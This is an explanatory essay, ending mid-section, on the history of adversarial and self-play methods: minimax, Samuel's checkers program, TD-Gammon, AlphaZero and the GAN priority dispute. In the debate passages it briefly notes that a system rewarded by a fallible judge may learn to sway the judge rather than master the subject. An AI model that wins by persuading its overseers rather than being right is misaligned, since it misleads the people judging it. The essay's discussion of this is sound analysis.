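# Adversarial and self-play methods in machine learning: where the ideas came from and how often they were rediscovered

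## What adversarial methods have in common, and how to trace an idea

Adversarial methods in machine learning improve a program, or look for its faults, by setting an opponent against it. The opponent may be the program itself, as in self-play, where a chess or Go system trains on games against itself or earlier copies. It may be a program with a different job, as in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and each is rewarded for winning. In red teaming, people or models attack a system to look for its failures before others find them. Researchers have built such methods since the 1950s.

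Adversarial methods resemble one another, so each new one raises the question of whether its inventors took the idea from older work or reached it independently. The answer matters for more than credit, because an old method has known failures and remedies, and people who do not know where their method came from may have to rediscover both.

### The parts of a learning system

Most of these programs are neural networks. A neural network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. A single number called the loss measures how far the output is from what the trainer wanted, and training changes the weights in small steps to lower it. A large language model is a neural network trained this way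 on large amounts of text, and it can then continue, translate or summarise text.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of example answers. The system tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards behaviour that scores well. For language models, the score often comes from people, who say which of several outputs they prefer. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

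In an adversarial method, one system's loss or reward depends on what another system does. If the other system is also learning, the first system's objective changes during training.

### A game on a small table

The following invented example illustrates the theory and, later, the history. Each morning, a delivery firm's planning program sends a van by either the coast road or the hill road. A disruptor program closes one of the two roads without access to the planner's choice. The table shows how many minutes late the van is in each case.

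| | Disruptor closes the coast road | Disruptor closes the hill road |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner takes the coast road** | 60 | 0 |
| **Planner takes the hill road** | 20 | 40 |

The planner loses exactly what the disruptor gains, so this is a zero-sum game. A cautious planner compares worst cases and takes the hill road, where it can lose at most 40 minutes, because it could lose 60 on the coast road. This is the minimax choice, the move with the best worst-case outcome over all the opponent's replies. The disruptor can reason the same way. It closes the coast road because that guarantees it a gain of at least 20 minutes, while closing the hill road guarantees it nothing.

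The planner can limit its loss to 40, but the disruptor can guarantee a loss of only 20. Because these guarantees differ, every cell of the table gives at least one side a reason to switch roads. If the planner always takes the hill road, the disruptor will learn to close it. The planner then does better on the coast road, the disruptor closes that road instead, and the planner goes back to the hills.

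If both sides choose at random with the right probabilities, they reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Suppose the planner takes the coast road on one morning in four, at random, and the hill road otherwise. If the disruptor closes the coast road, the average delay is ¼ × 60 + ¾ × 20 = 30 minutes. If it closes the hill road, the average is ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 40 = 30 minutes. If the disruptor tosses a coin to decide which road to close, either road delays the planner by 30 minutes on average. Neither side can improve on this average alone, and 30 minutes is called the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has an equilibrium, provided that the players may randomise.

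The theorem guarantees that the equilibrium exists, but not that two learning programs will find it. A program that only adjusts to its opponent's latest strategy may cycle through strategies indefinitely.

### Two parties and a verdict

If we remove the van, the roads and the minutes, we are left with two parties with opposed objectives and a rule or judge that turns what they do into a score. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) defines debate in these terms. One player chooses a strategy *A* and the other a strategy *B*, they exchange messages, and a verifier computes a number *V* from the exchange. The first player receives *V* and the second receives −*V*.

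A recent method for training models on images has the same skeleton with different flesh. In *DUEL* (2026), a Challenger writes two claims about a picture, one true and one false, with as small a difference between them as it can manage. A Solver has to judge whether the claims hold. The training objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R_S-\lambda R_{\text{stealth}}\right]$$

where θ stands for the Solver's weights, φ for the Challenger's, and 𝔼 for the average over pictures. *R*<sub>S</sub> is the Solver's reward. *R*<sub>stealth</sub> is a bonus to the Challenger for keeping the false claim close to the true one, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The Solver pushes the whole expression up and the Challenger pushes it down. Strictly, the two rewards do not cancel, because the Challenger collects a bonus that nobody pays. But the Solver has no influence on the bonus, so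 subtracting it from the Solver's score changes nothing about how the Solver should play, and the game is zero-sum in effect.

Methods of this form vary. The parties may be two copies of one system or, as here, two systems with different tasks, and one or both may learn. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes work by Amit and colleagues in which a "prover" model learns to demonstrate that its outputs are correct, while the verifier that checks the demonstration stays fixed. Much red teaming is also one-sided, since the attacker adapts but the system under attack doesn't change until somebody repairs it.

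The way the winner is decided probably makes the most practical difference between these methods. In Go, the rules determine who won, with little computation and no error. In a GAN, the data determine the right answer, since each image either came from the collection of real ones or did not. A computation can check whether a proof is valid. In debate, the judge may be a human, who can be wrong, tired or charmed. Learning to win under the rules of Go means learning to play Go, but a player that learns to win before a fallible judge may have learned either the subject or how to sway the judge.

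Names are a poor guide to how these methods are related. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey of ways to train language models with less human labour, defines self-play as an agent learning by playing against itself, and lists generator–discriminator training and debate as its two representative kinds. Someone who knows the term from board games might not expect it to include either.

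### Four ways to be related

We can also invent a history for the van example. In 1988 a railway engineer publishes the planner and the disruptor in a transport journal as "fault-driven scheduling". In 2021 a machine-learning group publishes "roadblock training", in which two neural networks play the same roles on the map of a whole city. How might the two methods be related?

The group may have got the idea from the engineer's paper, or from somebody who had read it, which would be descent. Or its members may have reached the same idea from their own problem without encountering the engineer's work, directly or indirectly, which would be independent rediscovery. Independent rediscovery is common in science. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described it as a failure of transmission, in which a published discovery gets lost among everything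 else and someone has to make it again. Merton noted that many people had already made this observation about science, and that they had mostly done little with it.

Renaming means that the group knows about "fault-driven scheduling" and uses it under the name "roadblock training", with or without credit. Complaints about the practice are old. Merton quotes the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin on colleagues who used "new terms for old concepts to give them a look of originality". The motive need not be to look original, since a method that moves to a new field often needs a name that people there will understand. Revival means that people knew the method but had left it alone, say because the computers of 1988 could handle only a dozen roads, and the group takes it up again because faster chips have made it work.

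These labels can overlap. A revival is usually also a descent, but after a long gap, and it may have a new name. A single idea can't be both an independent rediscovery and a descent, so most of the work of tracing an idea is telling those two apart.

### What counts as evidence

Historians of ideas have set a high standard for proving influence. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, writing about literary borrowing in *Verbal Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2025), says that a similar passage in a book the author could have read proves nothing until one also shows that the author was unlikely to write it for other reasons. Hyrkkänen's *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish critique of explaining ideas by influences, goes further and holds that intellectual influence is practically impossible to prove. That seems too pessimistic for machine learning.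 Papers carry dates and reference lists, early drafts often stay online, and many of the inventors are alive to answer questions, though each kind of evidence can mislead.

**Citation in the first paper.** A group that cites earlier work knew of it by the time it published. It may have learned of that work from a reviewer shortly before publication, so the earliest public version of the paper is better evidence than the final one. The wording of a citation can also show whether one idea came from another. *Neural Interactive Proofs* studies prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to convince another that is learning to accept only correct answers. Anil and colleagues introduced these games in 2021. The paper acknowledges that it descends from their work by saying "we generalise and build on" the games, and it presents the work of Amit and colleagues as independent by calling it concurrent.

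A missing citation is much weaker evidence. *Problems of citation analysis* (MacRoberts and MacRoberts, 2010) examined the content of articles in biogeography, the study of where species live, and found that most of what had influenced them went uncited. Only some types of influential article were cited. *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986) had made a similar comparison and found that very little of the influence on articles appeared in their bibliographies. Citation customs in machine learning may differ, but there is no obvious reason to think they are much stricter. Very successful ideas also lose their citations because everyone knows them, which sociologists call obliteration by incorporation. For example, if a paper uses the word "minimax" without citing von Neumann, that doesn't suggest its authors are unaware of him.

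**Acknowledgement or interview.** One can ask inventors where an idea came from, but even an honest inventor may not know. In a 1956 textbook, the statistician W. Allen Wallis and Harry Roberts numbered each table by the page it was on, which they thought was a new idea. An economist wrote to point out that Dunlap and Kurtz had done the same in 1932. Wallis replied that the 1932 book was almost certainly in his own office, left there by a predecessor. He could not remember opening it, but thought it a real possibility that he had seen the numbering, forgotten it, and later thought of it again. Merton, who tells the story, calls such forgotten borrowing cryptomnesia.

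Inventors also have an interest in being seen as original. Merton's rule of thumb is that when a biographer says a scientist cared nothing for priority, a priority dispute is likely to appear not many pages later. One biographer described the surgeon William Halsted as "indifferent to matters of priority", then some twenty pages later printed a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated a rival's work by five or six years. So an inventor's statement that an idea came from someone else ("we got this from the engineer") deserves more weight than a claim of independence ("we had never seen it"). The claim of independence may be true, but people would also make it, and believe it, if it were false.

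**Shared authors.** If the engineer or one of her former students is an author of the 2021 paper, that is strong, easily checked evidence that the group had access to the old idea. It doesn't prove that they used it, as the book on Wallis's shelf shows, and an author may develop a second method independently of the first. Comparing author lists also misses a colleague who described the old paper in conversation but isn't an author of either paper.

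A **formal reduction** shows that one method is a special case of another, or that the two are the same method in different notation. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) describes several systems with a single scheme, in which a generator produces attempts and a verifier scores them. These systems include AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by self-play, and SPIN, a way of training a language model against its own earlier versions. The paper adds that SPIN's adversarial arrangement is closely related to that of GANs. Anything proved about the general scheme holds for every method in it. But the scheme isn't evidence that one method historically came from another, because it was written years after AlphaZero and GANs and doesn't show what their inventors had read.

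Historians of political thought warn against reading later ideas into earlier texts. Quentin Skinner's *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969) gives the example of Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer who made some Aristotelian remarks about a ruler's executive role and the people's legislative one. A modern reader thinks at once of the separation of powers, a doctrine to which Marsilius could not have meant to contribute. It is easy to make the same mistake with adversarial methods, because almost any contest with a score fits the description "two parties and a verdict". That resemblance is weak evidence that two methods are historically connected. The evidence is stronger when they share the same training step in detail, and stronger still when they share a detail that neither method required.

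Results carried over from earlier work can suggest where a method came from. Suppose the engineer found in 1988 that a disruptor with no limits closes every road and the planner learns nothing, and so allowed it three closures a day. If the 2021 paper also starts with a limit of three, its method probably descends from the engineer's, even without a citation. If the group instead spent two years finding out why its planner learned nothing, it probably hadn't read the engineer's work.

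This test catches things that the reference list misses, but it has two weaknesses. First, old results may fail to carry over simply because they do not apply. Von Neumann's theorem covers a table with finitely many moves, which is different from two networks with millions of weights adjusting to each other step by step. Second, results may carry over late, after a third party has noticed the likeness and told both sides. A limit of three closures in the group's first paper would suggest that the idea came from the engineer, but the same limit in its fifth paper may only mean that someone had written to the group about the likeness.

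## Self-play in board games from Samuel to AlphaZero

Self-play in board games probably has the best-documented history of any adversarial method. It runs from a checkers program of the 1950s, through a backgammon program of the 1990s, to AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules alone. The developers described their programs in detail and usually named the work they built on.

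### Samuel's checkers program

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent his spare time on a program that learned to play checkers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes it. Samuel considered a neural network but decided against it because the networks people could then build were tiny compared with those of animals. His program instead scored a board position with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces or the freedom to move.

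To choose a move, the program usually searched at least three moves ahead, and further if a capture was pending. It scored the position at the end of each line of play, then worked backwards by minimax, taking the highest score at its own turns and the lowest at its opponent's.

Learning meant finding good weights. Samuel first had the program learn while playing both sides, with little success, so he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during play, while Beta kept its weights fixed for the whole game. After each exchange of moves, Alpha compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score its look-ahead gave the new one. If the new score was higher, the earlier one was probably too low, and Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour. Beta took over Alpha's weights whenever Alpha won. Each loss gave Alpha a black mark,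 and after three of these the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero to get it out of a dead end.

In a first run of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. But its learning was erratic, so Samuel made several repairs, including having Beta copy Alpha only after Alpha had won a majority of games, since a single win could be luck. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six. According to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*, the program beat Robert Nealey, a self-described checkers master, in 1962, but its later record against people was mixed. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) reported much better play and an improved way of learning from recorded games, but the program still could not outplay masters.

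The result of a game determined which player copied the other and which received a black mark, but Alpha's move-by-move corrections did not use it. They only brought earlier scores into line with later ones. Samuel noticed that a useless score could meet that requirement. If the program scored positions by counting the squares on the board, for example, the score would never change, so earlier and later scores would always match. He prevented this by including a term for piece advantage that Alpha could not change.

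### TD-Gammon

In 1988 Richard Sutton published temporal-difference learning, a general method for learning from the difference between successive predictions. Gerald Tesauro, at IBM, applied it to backgammon. His paper *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* describes this as apparently the first use of Sutton's algorithm on a complex task.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains how the resulting program, TD-Gammon, learned. A neural network takes in a board position and estimates how the game will end. (It has four outputs, for an ordinary win or a double-stake win by either side, but one is enough to show the method.) After each roll of the dice, the network scores every position that a legal move could lead to, and the program plays the move that is best for the side whose turn it is. The same network plays both sides, starting from random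 weights. After each move, the program changes the weights by this rule:

$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here *Y*<sub>t</sub> is the network's estimate of White's chance of winning from position *t*, and *w* stands for the weights. The step size α keeps each change small. The gradient ∇<sub>w</sub>*Y*<sub>k</sub> measures how strongly each weight affects the estimate for position *k*. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions.

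Take a single weight, with invented numbers. Let α be 0.1 and λ be 0.7. The network puts White's chance at 0.54 in the second position of a game and 0.64 in the third. The gradient for our weight was 0.2 at the first position and 0.3 at the second. The change is

0.1 × (0.64 − 0.54) × (0.7 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3) = 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.44 = 0.0044.

A weight of 0.5000 becomes 0.5044, and the network now rates both earlier positions slightly higher. At the end of the game, the actual result, 1 for a White win and 0 for a loss, replaces the next estimate. This result brings in information from outside the network, which spreads over many games from the last positions back to the first.

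Games between random networks could last thousands of moves, against 50 or 60 in human play. The network learned anyway. With nothing but the bare board as input, it came level with Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input, so the versions that challenged the best human players were not free of human knowledge. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning lists the versions in its chapter *Applications and Case Studies*:

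| Version | Self-play games | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 (bare board) | 300,000 | other programs | tied for best |
| 1.0 | 300,000 | Robertie, Magriel and others | −13 points in 51 games |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | various grandmasters | −7 points in 38 games |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | Robertie | −1 point in 40 games |
| 3.0 | 1,500,000 | Kazaros | +6 points in 20 games |

Tesauro's own figure is 200,000 training games for the best network given only the bare board. The matches were short for a game with dice, but experts who analysed the program's moves also rated it close to or better than the best humans. TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For some 30 years, they had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a bold move called slotting. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured another move, and within a few years slotting had almost vanished from tournaments.

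### Games without dice

Researchers who tried self-play on games other than backgammon were mostly disappointed, although TD-Gammon had made it look like a general method. *Using Temporal Difference Learning to Train Players of Nondeterministic Board Games* (Matthews, 2006) reports that attempts on chess and Go had little success.

Tesauro had expected self-play to have more trouble in other games than in backgammon, and thought the dice were much of the reason. Dice push a program into positions it would not have chosen. Without them, a program that always plays its favourite move may see only a narrow part of the game and settle on a terrible strategy that works when it plays itself. Dice also help bring games to an end, as does the rule that pieces move only forwards. In a game without dice, two random players might repeat positions indefinitely and never get a result to learn from. A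 small change in a backgammon position also usually makes a small change in the chance of winning, which is easier for a network to learn than the abrupt wins and losses of chess.

Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, gave some support to the idea that backgammon was unusually easy to learn through self-play. Instead of using temporal-difference learning, they started with a champion network whose weights were all zero, played it against slightly altered versions of itself, and moved its weights towards those of the versions that won. This crude procedure also produced a competitive player.

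But a lack of randomness can't have been the whole problem, because researchers knew how to add it. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski did so by choosing moves partly at random. Their plain network still needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak free program, though a network designed around the structure of Go learned much more efficiently.

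Programs trained on self-play games also did well outside backgammon, in Othello, Scrabble and checkers. Meep, a chess program that started from random weights and learned by self-play, won 13 of 15 games against international masters. But like the other programs, it relied on features designed by people. It also relied on alpha-beta search, a faster form of minimax look-ahead that skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. Outside backgammon, almost nobody had achieved strong play with a neural network given only the board position.

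### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to imitate human experts and then improved by self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a loop in which a search improves on the network's moves and the network then learns from the search.

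AlphaGo Zero's network takes in the board position and outputs a probability for each legal move, **p**, and a value, *v*, for how likely the current player is to win. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only a sample of the possible continuations. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position. At each step it favours moves that have led to good values so far, and moves with a high **p** that the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates that position's value, and the search adds the estimate to the running average for each move that led there. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

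Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The search begins with the first move, finds a strong reply to it, and shifts its attention to the second. The final counts might be 320, 1,200 and 80 visits, or shares of 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. These shares, written **π**, usually make a better guide to the right move than the network's own probabilities. When the game is over, the program also knows the winner, *z*, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then lowers the loss

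$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities towards the search's shares, so the network would raise the second move's probability from 0.30 towards 0.75. The last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the process repeats.

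AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals. Progress was smooth, without the cycling and forgetting that earlier work had suggested would occur.

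Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero dropped the tricks that relied on the symmetry of the Go board, allowed for draws, and used almost the same settings for every game. The team trained a separate network for each game and played 100-game matches against the champion programs Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi, and against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days in Go.

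| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 |

### What had changed since TD-Gammon

AlphaGo Zero made up for Go's lack of dice much as Tesauro had suggested in 1995. For the first 30 moves of each training game, the program picked each move at random, with probability proportional to how often its search had visited that move. It also added noise to the network's probabilities so that it might try any move. A cap of 722 moves ensured that every game ended. The early work on Go shows, though, that such remedies were not enough in the 1990s.

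Monte Carlo tree search, which dates only from 2006, probably mattered more. A neural network's estimates contain errors, and minimax selects extreme values, so it tends to carry the largest error back to the current position. Monte Carlo tree search averages the estimates, so many of the errors cancel. Silver and colleagues suggest that this may be why their network worked with this search when earlier networks could not compete in alpha-beta programs. Search during play added greatly to AlphaGo Zero's strength. The full program rated 5,185 and its network without search 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

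TD-Gammon and AlphaZero also ran on very different hardware. IBM says that TD-Gammon played about 300,000 games in a month on one workstation, or roughly 400 an hour. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and in chess it played nearly five million an hour, running 800 simulations for each move. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) recalls that games researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful, a view that many master's theses had confirmed. Graphics processors began to change that view in 2013, when a network learned to play Atari video games from the screen.

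Better network design also helped. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of layer raised AlphaGo's rating by over 600 Elo points, and that merging two separate networks into one added around 600 more. The delay had several causes. Dice let self-play succeed at backgammon with the technology of 1992, but success in the other games required better search, better networks and much more computing power.

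### An exact verdict, free of charge

All these programs also depended on the rules of the game to determine, exactly and with little computation, who won or whether the game was drawn. Their designers did not have to build a way to do this. AlphaZero could learn from 44 million chess games because nobody had to judge them. The rules also let the program simulate the consequences of moves during its search.

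A learning program gets better at whatever it is scored on. Samuel pointed out that reversing the sign of the piece-advantage term would make his program play give-away checkers, and that learning would make it better at giving pieces away.

AlphaGo Zero gives an idea of the harm a slightly wrong verdict might do. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate human players. It correctly predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, against 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught program was stronger within a day. Anyone judging the two by their agreement with experts, a seemingly reasonable measure of skill at Go, would have picked the weaker player.

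Even in Go, determining the exact result took some care. Human players agree when a game is over, and the usual scoring is not well defined if they stop before settling the borders. DeepMind therefore trained the program under rules that can score any final position, and used the usual Chinese rules for matches. To save time, the program resigned training games that looked lost, but it played one in ten to the end so that the team could keep wrongful resignations below 5%. The team could check this shortcut because playing a game to the end always gave the true result. Debate, which its inventors compared to Go, offers no such check, and neither does most self-play on text.

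### Lineage

The link from Samuel to TD-Gammon is well attested. Tesauro mentions Samuel's program in the first sentence of his article and credits the learning method to Sutton. In *Applications and Case Studies*, Sutton and Barto call Samuel's work "an important precursor" and describe him as one of the first to use what "we would now call temporal-difference learning". Sutton turned Samuel's comparison of earlier and later scores into a general method with a name and a theory. He had the most to gain from claiming the idea for himself, so his acknowledgment of Samuel is strong evidence of the link.

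The link to AlphaGo Zero is just as clear, but easier to miss. In their 2017 announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis refer to "a novel form of reinforcement learning" and name no predecessor from outside DeepMind. The scientific paper cites Samuel and Tesauro only in its methods section, where Silver and colleagues trace temporal-difference learning to Samuel and list Tesauro's TD-Gammon among earlier successes of self-play. The AlphaZero paper cites Samuel but leaves out TD-Gammon. The omission was not due to ignorance, since most of the same people had cited TD-Gammon two months earlier.

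AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero share authors with earlier self-play programs, which confirms the line of descent. David Silver, the lead author of both papers, had worked on Meep and on an earlier self-play program for Go. Matthew Lai, another AlphaZero author, had written Giraffe, a chess program that trained a neural network by self-play. AlphaGo Zero also resembles Samuel's program in how it replaced the current best player. A new network began generating the training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best, a margin meant to rule out luck. Samuel had required a majority of wins for the same reason. AlphaZero learned without this rule, so the method did not require it, and its presence in both programs suggests influence. But the precaution is obvious enough that the two teams could easily have thought of it separately.

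Two groups may have independently discovered how to train a network towards the results of a search. Anthony, Tian and Barber published a program for the board game Hex in 2017 that did this, as AlphaGo Zero did. The AlphaGo Zero paper does not cite their work, and the AlphaZero paper describes their method as "AlphaZero-like". The dates are consistent with both groups reaching the idea at about the same time, but a missing citation is weak evidence that they did so independently.

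AlphaZero therefore descends from Samuel's work by way of temporal-difference learning, and researchers credited their predecessors along the way. It is only partly a revival, because researchers kept working on self-play between 1992 and 2017. Most of them, however, had given up on using neural networks to evaluate board positions until faster hardware and a search method that better tolerated the networks' errors made this approach work.

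## The dispute over who invented generative adversarial networks

The people who built self-play programs mostly agree on where their methods came from, but researchers disagree about who invented generative adversarial networks. Ian Goodfellow and seven colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced them in June 2014. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his early work on neural networks, holds that they are a special case of a system he published in 1990 and closely related to another from 1991. Much of the record is public, including the first draft of the 2014 paper, the anonymous reviews of it and the authors' reply.

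### The 2014 method

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers, *z*, into an image, *G*(*z*). The discriminator *D* takes in an image *x*, real or generated, and outputs the probability *D*(*x*) that it is real. They play the game

$$\min_G\max_D V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

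The first term is high when the discriminator assigns high probabilities to real images, and the second is high when it assigns low probabilities to generated images. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase *V* and the generator to decrease the second term, the only one it can affect.

An invented example with two outcomes shows where this leads. Instead of images, the data are days from a weather archive, 80% of them dry and 20% wet. Early in training, the generator makes 40% of its days dry and 60% wet. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

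$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

where *p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) is the share of outcome *x* in the data and *p*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) is its share in the generator's output. A dry day gets 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = ⅔, and a wet day gets 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = ¼. The value of the game is then

0.8 ln ⅔ + 0.2 ln ¼ + 0.4 ln ⅓ + 0.6 ln ¾ ≈ −1.21.

The discriminator rates dry days as more likely to be real, so the generator makes more of them. If 80% of its days are dry, as in the data, the discriminator's best output is ½ for either kind of day, and the value falls to 2 ln ½ = −ln 4 ≈ −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest value the generator can reach against the best discriminator, and that it does so only when it matches the data exactly.

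However, the generator may overshoot. Against a discriminator frozen at ⅔ and ¼, its best reply is to make every day dry. A new discriminator would then give any wet day a probability of 1 of being real, and the generator would switch to wet days, just as the planner and the disruptor kept moving between the coast and the hills. In practice, the two networks take small steps in turn. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that training converges if the discriminator is optimal at every step and the generator's probabilities can change freely. Real training adjusts a network's weights instead, and they concede in the published version that "the proofs do not apply".

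The formula also gives a bad generator little to learn from. If the discriminator gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, the second term hardly changes as the fake improves. The paper therefore suggests training the generator to maximise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead, which gives a learning signal 99 times as strong at that point. The equilibrium stays the same, but the game is no longer strictly zero-sum because the two networks don't share one objective.

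The first results were modest. The method ranked first of four on handwritten digits and second on faces, based on an estimate of how likely the generator was to produce unseen test images. The team warned that this estimate was unreliable and did not claim that its images were better than anyone else's.

### Curiosity and unpredictable codes

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, describes both of his earlier systems. Artificial curiosity was a way to make a reinforcement learner explore when nobody was rewarding it. A controller, *C*, chooses an action *x*, and the environment responds with an observation *y*. A second network, the world model *M*, predicts *y* from *x*. The world model learns to make its errors smaller, while the controller's reward is the size of those errors:

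$$\max_C\min_M\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim C}\left[\lVert y-M(x)\rVert^2\right]$$

For example, once a robot has pushed a ball many times, its world model can predict how the ball will roll. Pushing the ball then brings no reward, so the controller switches to the cupboard door. Schmidhuber trained the controller with backpropagation, the standard way of computing how each weight affects an error. He ran it back through the world model into the controller, extending a technique that others had developed for simpler networks.

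Schmidhuber pointed out a flaw in this system in 1991. A television showing random noise always produces prediction errors, so the controller may keep watching it forever. He proposed rewarding the controller for the world model's improvement instead of its errors. Noise then brings no lasting reward, because the model can't get better at predicting it.

Predictability minimization, from 1991, has a different purpose. An encoder network, *E*, turns an image into a short code of *m* numbers between 0 and 1. For each number *y*<sub>i</sub>, a predictor *P*<sub>i</sub> tries to guess it from all the others. The encoder tries to make the guesses fail:

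$$\max_E\min_P\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\left[\left(y_i-P_i(y_{j\neq i})\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose two code units both switch on for bright images. Each can be predicted from the other, so the encoder does better on its objective if one of them responds to something else. Switching that unit off permanently would not help, since a unit that never changes is perfectly predictable. For eight equally common images, the ideal code gives each image a different binary number from 000 to 111. Each of the three units is then on half the time and independent of the other two, so the best prediction for it is always ½. By 1996, Schmidhuber and his colleagues had applied simple versions of the method to photographs, and the code units had become detectors for bars and spots similar to those neuroscientists find in animals.

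### From curiosity to a GAN, line by line

Schmidhuber's claim became stronger as he revised his paper. In the first version, from June 2019, he wrote that GANs "can be formulated as a special case" of artificial curiosity. In September he called them an application of it, and by April 2020 he had changed the title to state that they are special cases. His argument starts with artificial curiosity and adds restrictions one at a time.

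| Artificial curiosity | Restriction | Counterpart in a GAN |
|---|---|---|
| The controller takes many actions in a row | It takes one action per trial | The generator makes one image |
| The controller observes its environment | It observes nothing and relies on internal randomness | The generator starts from random numbers |
| A learner takes some random actions in order to explore | In a fixed share of trials, a real pattern from a set *X* replaces the controller's output | The discriminator also sees real images |
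| The environment responds with an observation *y* | *y* is 1 if the pattern belongs to *X*, and 0 otherwise | Each image has a label, real or fake |
| The world model predicts *y* | It predicts a single bit | The discriminator judges the image |
| The controller maximises the world model's error | No change | The generator tries to fool the discriminator |

Much of this argument is correct. Both systems have two networks, one trained to increase a quantity that the other is trained to decrease, and in both the error signal travels back through the judging network into the other. The 1990 controller contained random units, so it could produce a range of outputs. It could also act over many steps, unlike an ordinary GAN generator, so the older system is more general in that respect.

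The change from squared errors to logarithms doesn't matter much either. If half the trials use real patterns and the labels are right, the game becomes

$$\max_C\min_M\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[(1-M(x))^2\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\left[M(x)^2\right]$$

The best world model has the same outputs as the best discriminator, ⅔ for a dry day and ¼ for a wet one. Its average squared error is 0.208. The controller can raise this error to at most 0.25, and only by making 80% of its days dry. So the squared-error game also ends with a generator that matches the data.

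The problem is the rule that *y* is 1 if the pattern belongs to the set. The weather archive contains both dry and wet days, so whatever the controller produces is in the set, *y* is always 1, and the world model soon predicts this without error. A controller that produces only dry days therefore does as well as one that produces dry and wet days in the right proportions. Membership in the set doesn't depend on how often a pattern occurs, so the controller can't learn these frequencies as a GAN does.

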